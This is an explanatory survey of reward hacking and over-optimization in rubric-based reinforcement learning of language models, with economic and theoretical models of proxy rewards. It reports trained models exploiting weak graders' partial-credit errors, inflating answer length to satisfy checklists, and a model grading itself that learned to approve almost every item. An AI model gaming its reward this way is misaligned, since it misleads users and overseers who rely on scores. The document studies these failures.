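Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

reward = (weights of good points present + weights of bad points absent) / sum of all weights

The result lies between 0 and 1, and GRPO uses it like any other score.

Suppose someone who takes ibuprofen every day for back pain has just started lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and asks whether to keep taking the ibuprofen. An invented rubric with four criteria might grade two answers like this:

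| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that the combination can harm the kidneys | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Names another painkiller to ask about | 2 | No | Yes |
| Advises speaking to a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Answer A is four sentences long and advises against daily ibuprofen until a pharmacist or doctor agrees. Answer B is two pages long and adds the false claim that taking the drugs four hours apart avoids the problem, which could persuade the person to carry on as before. A doctor would prefer A, but if these two answers form a group, GRPO gives B an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1.

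A fifth criterion could fix this. If the rubric also lists "gives false reassurance about combining the drugs" as a bad point with a weight of 5, A scores 13/15, or 0.87, and B scores 10/15, or 0.67. But whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate the mistake. A general criterion such as "contains no false medical statements" covers more mistakes, but it only works if the grader can recognise them.

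### Training on medical and science rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. For each subject, they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as judges.

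#### Fooling the grader

To measure how far the model exploited the grader's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated, every 25 updates, what share of the criteria newly accepted by the grader, by weight, all three judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The reward kept climbing while the judges' score levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited GPT-4o-mini on the medical prompts just as much.

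The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related statement in place of the required one. For example, a grader might accept a general remark about side effects as a warning about the kidneys. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

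Stopping earlier would have limited the damage. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 updates and then fell to 0.277, a decline that was not visible in the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the model without the rubric. This gap was smallest within 100 updates of the peak in the judges' score.

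Some of the mistakes attributed to GPT-OSS-120B may be the judges' own mistakes. When medical and science experts marked individual criteria, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as each of the three judges did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts somewhat less.

#### Satisfying an incomplete list

Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can't penalise what the rubric leaves out. The three judges compared medical answers from before training with answers from after training with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also scored the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

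| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. After training, the model met far more criteria of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second, and its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

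The lower score for factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that the model's statements became less reliable. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria made more false claims, but mainly because they made more claims of every kind. The judges' scale counts errors, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower score. Counting errors is reasonable for medical advice, because each false claim can do harm.

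The overall score fell less with a more accurate grader. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Even in the best of these runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons with the original. Each setting had a single training run, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

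#### Who gave the verdicts

Language models gave all of these overall verdicts. The experts only marked individual criteria, on answers from older models, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask people to compare answers from before and after training. The judges also had instructions that favoured short answers, with a response that listed many items and got several wrong scoring below a shorter, fully accurate one. Doctors and patients might share that preference, but the size of the drop depends partly on the instruction.

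The drop was also much smaller on HealthBench's questions, where the overall score of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and the judges didn't use them for the overall score. A likelier reason is that answers to these questions grew by only about two thirds, instead of almost tripling.

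### Training on verifiable instructions

Ordinary code can check whether a text follows some instructions, such as a word limit, a required phrase or a number of paragraphs. The best-known benchmark of this kind, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, and IFBench is a harder alternative.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, on the same 25 types of instruction, using such code as the reward. The model's IFEval score rose from 73.9% to 88.9%. Its scores on three maths benchmarks stayed the same or rose by about a point, so the training didn't damage that unrelated skill. The researchers did not measure whether its answers became better or worse in general.

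An answer can pass every check of this kind and still be useless. In one of their examples, the answer must list two science-fiction books and who wrote them, then end with "Happy Reading!" Code can confirm that the list has two items and that the ending is right, but a list of two cookbooks would also pass.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on general quality. Its reward combines a rubric, a single overall mark out of 10 from the same language model, and code checks for any instruction that code can verify. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model several times, changing only the reward. In the table, WritingBench is a set of writing tasks scored by GPT-4.1.

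| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall mark | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall mark and code checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Adding the code checks raised IFEval by 3.5 points and WritingBench by 0.9, so rewarding word counts and required phrases did not make the writing worse. But the rest of the reward was also helping to maintain writing quality, so we can't tell from these runs what would happen to general quality if the code checks were the only reward.

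Rubric training without code checks can weaken instruction following. Weng and colleagues also tested Rubicon-Preview, a model that other researchers had trained on rubrics. It scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard, a model-judged test of difficult user requests, compared with 30.6 for the model it started from. But it scored 2.7 points lower on IFEval and 2.2 points lower on IFBench.

Weng and colleagues also had three annotators without special expertise compare 150 pairs of answers from the DeepSeek model before and after training with the full reward. The annotators did not know which answer was which. The majority preferred the trained model in 76 pairs and the original in 13, and called the other 61 a tie. The annotators were recruited internally and the test was small, but a margin that wide is unlikely to be chance. The result shows positive transfer from the combined reward, but not how much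 each part contributed.

### Many small marks or one overall mark

A language model grader can give an answer a single verdict instead of scoring it against a checklist. Dash and colleagues compared training on checklists with training on single verdicts, again using IFEval to measure the result. With the smaller grader, GPT-OSS-20B, checklist training reached 84.2% and single-verdict training 80.8%. With GPT-OSS-120B, single-verdict training did slightly better, reaching 85.6% compared with 85.0% for checklists.

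The checklist helps a weak grader because averaging reduces noise. A yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4. If a grader makes independent errors on K items, the variance of their average is at most

1/(4K)

so six items reduce this limit to 1/24. Real errors are not fully independent, which makes the benefit smaller. The disadvantage is partial credit. An answer that follows two of three instructions earns 0.67, even if the missing one makes it worthless to the user. A more accurate grader has less noise to remove, so partial credit is more likely to outweigh the benefit.

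Weng and colleagues found the same pattern on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a scoring method puts better answers above worse ones. Rubrics scored higher than overall marks with a weaker grader (72.2 against 66.3) but lower with a stronger one (77.0 against 80.0). Combining rubrics with overall marks beat either method alone, scoring 76.5 with the weaker grader and 84.7 with the stronger one.

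The grading method that ranks answers best isn't always the best reward. In the training runs above, Weng and colleagues used the stronger grader, which ranked answers better with overall marks than with the rubric. Training on the rubric still raised the WritingBench score by 7.5 points, compared with 2.8 for training on the overall mark. But WritingBench also scores writing with rubrics, so it may favour a model trained on them.

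Both approaches can fail if the grader is also being trained. When Dash and colleagues had Command R7B grade its own answers during training, it learned to approve almost every checklist item, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. Training the model on correctly labelled examples and penalising suspicious approvals prevented this, and the score rose to 77.0%.

#### Feedback on each dimension

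GRPO adds up an answer's rubric scores before it updates the model, so the update doesn't use information about which criteria the answer failed. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that can use this information in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. They had a language model read the feedback on these reports and rewrite the agent's instructions, instead of training the agent.

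A report with the wrong answer scored zero. Other reports were scored on whether their links worked, their sources were relevant and supported the claims, and their citations were numbered properly. When the feedback covered each of these separately, the new instructions raised the average score on unfamiliar topics by 0.075, from 0.682. When the feedback gave only the total, the average score fell by 0.021.

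Unlike a low total score, the detailed feedback could identify a specific problem, such as a cited page that didn't support a claim. In the main experiment, the language model responded to such comments with rules that apply to any topic, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking the page before citing it.

Lumer and colleagues ran each version only twice, and the search found no improvement in one of the runs with a single number. The evidence that the single number didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Language models did the scoring here too. One of the researchers checked a sample of 48 citations and, in 80% of the cases that could be compared, agreed with the model on whether the source supported the claim. That agreement is weak evidence of whether readers would find the reports better.

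### Rubrics learned from expert writing

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed a section from good research papers and had models write a replacement. When GPT-5.6 wrote the grading rubrics, the models' versions outscored the experts' originals every time. These rubrics tended to list the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section scored higher if it covered the whole paper, and experts lost points for anything they had deliberately left out.

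Li and colleagues then treated the experts' text as the standard. A language model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics to raise the experts' scores relative to the models'. On papers not used in this process, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the purpose of the section.

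One result suggests that this method learned to recognise more than superficial signs of human authorship. The experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers but only 0.37 for poorly written ones, although people had written both.

In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the writing of Qwen3.5-27B trained on the new rubrics to that of the original model, choosing its paper sections 16 times to 2 and its story continuations 19 times to 1. The researchers were judging their own method, and Li and colleagues call both studies preliminary. But the margins are very large, and the judges of the paper sections knew the material well because the sections came from their own papers.

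#### Using code to correct style

The training also distorted the style of the stories. Li and colleagues wrote code to measure how closely features such as sentence length and punctuation matched those in the author's original continuation, then multiplied the rubric reward by this similarity.

| Feature of the stories | Human authors | Before training | Rubric reward | Rubric and code reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
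| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The code moved the most distorted features back towards human writing without lowering the rubric score, but the trained model's vocabulary was still slightly less varied than before training.

Nobody compared the two trained versions, so it is unclear whether readers would notice the improvement. In the 19–1 vote, people preferred the version without the code reward to the original model, even though that version's sentences averaged 27 words.

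### Why some rubrics worked better

Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics made answers worse according to model judges, while people preferred the models trained by Weng and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. The studies used different models, tasks and judges, so the rubrics may not explain the whole difference, though some differences in design probably matter.

One difference between the studies is how they controlled length. Li and colleagues found in early tests that models without a length limit wrote sections up to three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores. They therefore asked for a length within about 15% of the original. Mahmoud and colleagues set only a high technical maximum, which left models plenty of room to gain points by adding material.

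The criteria also differed in content. Weng and colleagues used GPT-5 to write their rubrics. They told it to avoid criteria that a model could satisfy with keywords or extra length, and to favour criteria about how well the parts of an answer work together. In the ibuprofen example, one such criterion might be that the advice follows from the warnings. Answer B would fail this criterion because it warns about the kidneys and then explains how to keep taking both drugs.

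The overall mark in Weng and colleagues' reward seems to be another safeguard, but it can't be the whole explanation, because they steadily reduced its weight during training. In the last quarter, it made up at most a fifth of the reward. An accurate grader isn't enough either, since the medical answers got worse even with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader.

Even a good rubric can stop being useful once a model has trained on it. After Li and colleagues' first round of training on paper sections, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the human standard of 10. They then developed new rubrics aimed at the model's remaining faults. On these, the trained model scored 7.0, while the untrained model scored 10.4. The first rubrics alone would not have revealed this decline. Training on both sets brought the model's score on the new rubrics back to 10.4.

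## Why rewarding the measurable part can help or harm the rest

In the cases so far, training on a checkable skill has sometimes improved the overall quality of a model's outputs and sometimes damaged it, even when the rewards were similar. Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI developers faced it, because employers can also measure only part of the work they want.

### Paying for one task out of two

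Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests. (In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina had simply given her students answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.)

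In the model, an agent divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured work, and the agent chooses the efforts that leave the agent best off. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for the employer to set is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much extra effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The agent gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort for each extra unit of measured effort.

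Suppose a unit of either task is worth 1 to the employer. If the agent gives up 0.6 units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work, the best bonus is 0.4. If the tasks are complementary, so that each extra unit of measured work adds 0.6 units of unmeasured work, the best bonus is 1.6. Noisy measurement moves the best bonus closer to zero because it makes the agent's income less certain.

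The best bonus can also be zero. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and the builder can shift effort freely between the two, a builder offered any bonus for punctuality will put all their effort into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in this case, provided that the builder will do some work without a bonus.

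A language model doesn't get tired, so two qualities compete only if something other than effort is scarce. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers, it was length, since each fact added for the rubric made the answer less concise and more likely to contain an error. Li and colleagues removed this way of earning points by limiting the length of paper sections. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend the same kind of remedy when an employer can't reward a task because it is hard to measure. The employer can protect that task by restricting what else the worker may do.

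Writing code and writing tests look complementary, since rewarding a coding agent for its tests as well as its solutions helped it solve more tasks. Giving correct final answers and writing proofs should be complementary too, since both need accurate reasoning. The gap in performance between these two has narrowed, which is consistent with this, though developers may also have rewarded proofs directly.

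In the model, it also helps to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. Separating them matters less when the tasks barely compete. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained one image model on composition, text and human preference, and the three barely competed.

The economic model doesn't explain why people liked one trained version of FLUX.1 much less than another that drew text equally accurately. If improving text always reduced picture quality by a fixed amount, the two versions should have lost about the same amount. The agent in the economic model always earns the bonus with the least possible sacrifice, but training reinforces whichever successful outputs the image model happens to produce, and some of those sacrifice far more picture quality than accurate text requires.

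### Leaving an attribute out of the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens if an optimizer keeps increasing a *proxy*, their term for a reward that covers only some of the attributes people value. The optimizer has limited resources, so beyond some point it can increase the rewarded attributes only by reducing the others.

Suppose the quality of an output depends on two attributes, x and y:

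quality = √x + √y, with x + y ≤ 10

Because of the square roots, the first units of each attribute matter most. The reward is x alone, and the output starts with 2 units of each attribute.

| x | y | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first there are spare resources, so x can rise to 8 without reducing y, and quality rises by half. After that, every additional unit of x has to be taken from y. The first such unit lowers quality by 0.24 and the second by 0.84, because y becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. The reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

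The final quality of 3.16 is still higher than the initial 2.83. Whether optimization leaves people worse off therefore depends partly on where it starts. If the output had started at (5, 5), where quality reaches its maximum of 4.47, every increase in x would have lowered quality.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the result can become arbitrarily bad under two conditions. One is that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Formally, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be closed and bounded. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to cause that much harm. In the example, y can't fall below zero, so the damage stops at 3.16.

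A content recommendation system illustrates the result. People value its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of the squares of these four attributes can't exceed 100. If the reward covers any two of them, total utility rises at first but eventually falls below its starting level.

The theorem gives more reason to worry about rubrics for medical advice than about counting objects in pictures, because an omitted attribute can fall much lower in medical advice. A picture with a blank background may be dull, but its sign is still legible. A medical answer with a dangerous false claim can be worse than no answer.

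It also assumes that more of a rewarded attribute always earns more reward, which isn't true of many checkers. A picture of four giraffes gets full marks for "four giraffes", and no further change will raise the score. Once every picture in a group passes, GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. A rubric that awards points for including dozens of different things keeps rewarding additions for much longer, which may be one reason the medical answers almost tripled in length.

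The resource limit in the theorem is also fixed, but training can make a model more capable. If the limit in the example rose from 10 to 14 while x went from 8 to 10, y could grow from 2 to 4 and quality would reach 5.16. A model that learns to reason more accurately may improve in this way at things nobody rewarded.

#### Two remedies

One remedy is to stop the optimizer from changing whatever the reward leaves out. In the example, if y is fixed at 2, training ends at (8, 2), just before quality starts to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. A KL penalty is a crude version of this remedy because it discourages all changes alike, but it kept the quality scores of Liu and colleagues' image model nearly level.

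The alternative is to keep revising the reward. At (8, 2), a little more y adds twice as much quality as a little more x. Rewarding y from there until a little more of either adds the same quality leads to the best point, (5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision guarantees improvement if each new reward covers the attributes that currently matter most, the optimizer wastes nothing, and people step in before it has moved too far. Li and colleagues similarly wrote a second set of rubrics for the faults that remained after the first.

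### Distance from the starting model

If quality first rises and then falls, a developer needs to know when to stop. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the turning point for language models trained with a preference model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the preference model picks one.

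Their measure of distance is d, the square root of the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one. For the true reward R, measured from the starting model's average, they found

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times its own.

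Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger preference models had a smaller β. A smaller β can matter a great deal for reinforcement learning, because the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. If that ratio rises from 2 to 3, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4.

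The "true" reward in these experiments also came from a model, a preference model with 6 billion parameters, because collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive. This model labelled the data for the smaller preference models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The curves therefore show how far a small model can substitute for a larger one of the same family. They don't measure any difference between the larger model's scores and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

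#### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the preference model isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, the model gains half of what the score promises, but it never loses. For quality to fall, the relationship between score and quality has to change as the outputs change. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the preference model may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

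The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weaker grader followed this pattern. Its HealthBench score rose and then slipped while the reward kept climbing. The stronger grader was harder to exploit, much as larger preference models had a smaller β, but the answers still got worse overall because the rubrics left out too much. Gao and colleagues' curves can't show this kind of failure because they trained their small models on the same "true" reward they later used to score the results.

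Distance is also a poor way to compare training methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and some changes to a model increase the distance without affecting quality. In these experiments, a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, but Liu and colleagues found that it did more for their image model. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings. They also scored text with a learned preference model, while Liu and colleagues scored images with an object detector, so both findings may be right.

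#### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate preference model. The paper uses GPT-4's choices as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length in the training objective didn't remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

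Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the initial rise and add the effect of data. In their model, a developer has M comparisons between answers and allows a KL divergence of at most K. The average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread in the quality of possible answers and p is the share of them that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain can at first grow with √K, which is d, as in the earlier curves. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information.

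More data raises the limit very slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, though for the smallest preference model, log M itself fitted almost as well. They leave tests with human preferences and full policy training for future work, so this line of research still uses a model as the "true" reward four years after the original curves.

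### What mathematics training does to other skills

None of this theory predicts whether training on one skill will improve a model's other skills. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this for mathematics, where many developers train on final answers. They compared more than 20 open models with the models these were built from, using three groups of benchmarks: mathematics, other reasoning (such as science questions, coding and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning (such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage).

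Some of the models were trained with reinforcement learning and others with supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions word by word. All nine supervised models in the main table got worse at the non-reasoning tasks. Five of the six models trained with reinforcement learning got better, and the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, got slightly worse.

These models also differed in their data and starting points, so Huan and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with both methods on the same 47,000 maths problems. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. For supervised training, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers.

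| Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised training | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The published table gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning and supervised training both greatly improved mathematics scores, but supervised training more than halved the average score on non-reasoning tasks. Supervised training lowered the instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 70.0. Reinforcement learning raised the coding score from 29.7 to 40.6, while supervised training lowered it to 21.9.

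Reinforcement learning also changed the model less, even though Huan and colleagues had switched off the KL penalty. They had both versions write an email to a boss about quitting, and checked which words the original model would have ranked differently. The version trained with reinforcement learning had 14 such words or word pieces. The supervised version had 158, including many that were unnecessary in an email, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". This is probably because reinforcement learning trains the model on solutions it wrote itself, while supervised training makes it imitate another model's writing.

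#### Whether the pattern holds

Later work has weakened the simple rule that reinforcement learning generalizes and supervised training doesn't. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B on nearly the same maths problems. Both models got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

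They explain this through the strategies a model uses. Training on maths problems makes the model more likely to use the strategies that solve them, and this preference carries over to any task the model represents in a similar way. Performance on the new task improves if those strategies suit it. If none of them does, performance gets worse, even though the model could have solved the task with a strategy it now rarely tries. This defines complementary tasks more concretely, as tasks on which the same strategies work.

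Cheng and colleagues looked for such a shift by comparing 16 answers per question from the Qwen model before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 answers, so training did more than discard strategies. The original model may have used some of those strategies too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts.

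Training on proofs can also help with some tasks and hurt others. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to prove theorems using textbooks. One version also got better at finding information and applying unfamiliar material. But every version was worse than the starting model at following prescribed procedures, possibly because the training rewarded valid derivations more than attention to detailed instructions.

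Supervised training may have done poorly partly because the models had so little of it. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the weak transfer with the same short training, but got a different result with longer training. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually sees several attempts at each problem, while supervised training sees one solution. When they gave both methods the same number of attempts, about 138,000, supervised training did about as well as reinforcement learning on general reasoning. It did better with a suitable mix of data, though 90% of that mix came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

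#### Scores and human judgement

Almost all of this evidence is benchmark scores, and some of the changes in scores may have little to do with ability. Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base got 10.7% on a set of multiple-choice planning questions, which is probably worse than guessing. It reached 65.4% after reinforcement learning, and part of that gain may come from learning to give its answer in the expected form. After supervised training, the same model scored 2.3% on a test of telling facts from fabrications, much lower than a model that had merely forgotten facts would score by chance.

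A gain in an average score can come mostly from a few tests. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on maths raised the average score across twelve general benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. Three of those benchmarks account for about 8 of the 10 points, and the original model had scored below 24% on all three.

These studies show that training on one checkable skill can raise or lower others. None reports having people compare a model's ordinary answers from before and after maths training. Someone who asks for help with a difficult email would also care about tone, length and judgement, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.
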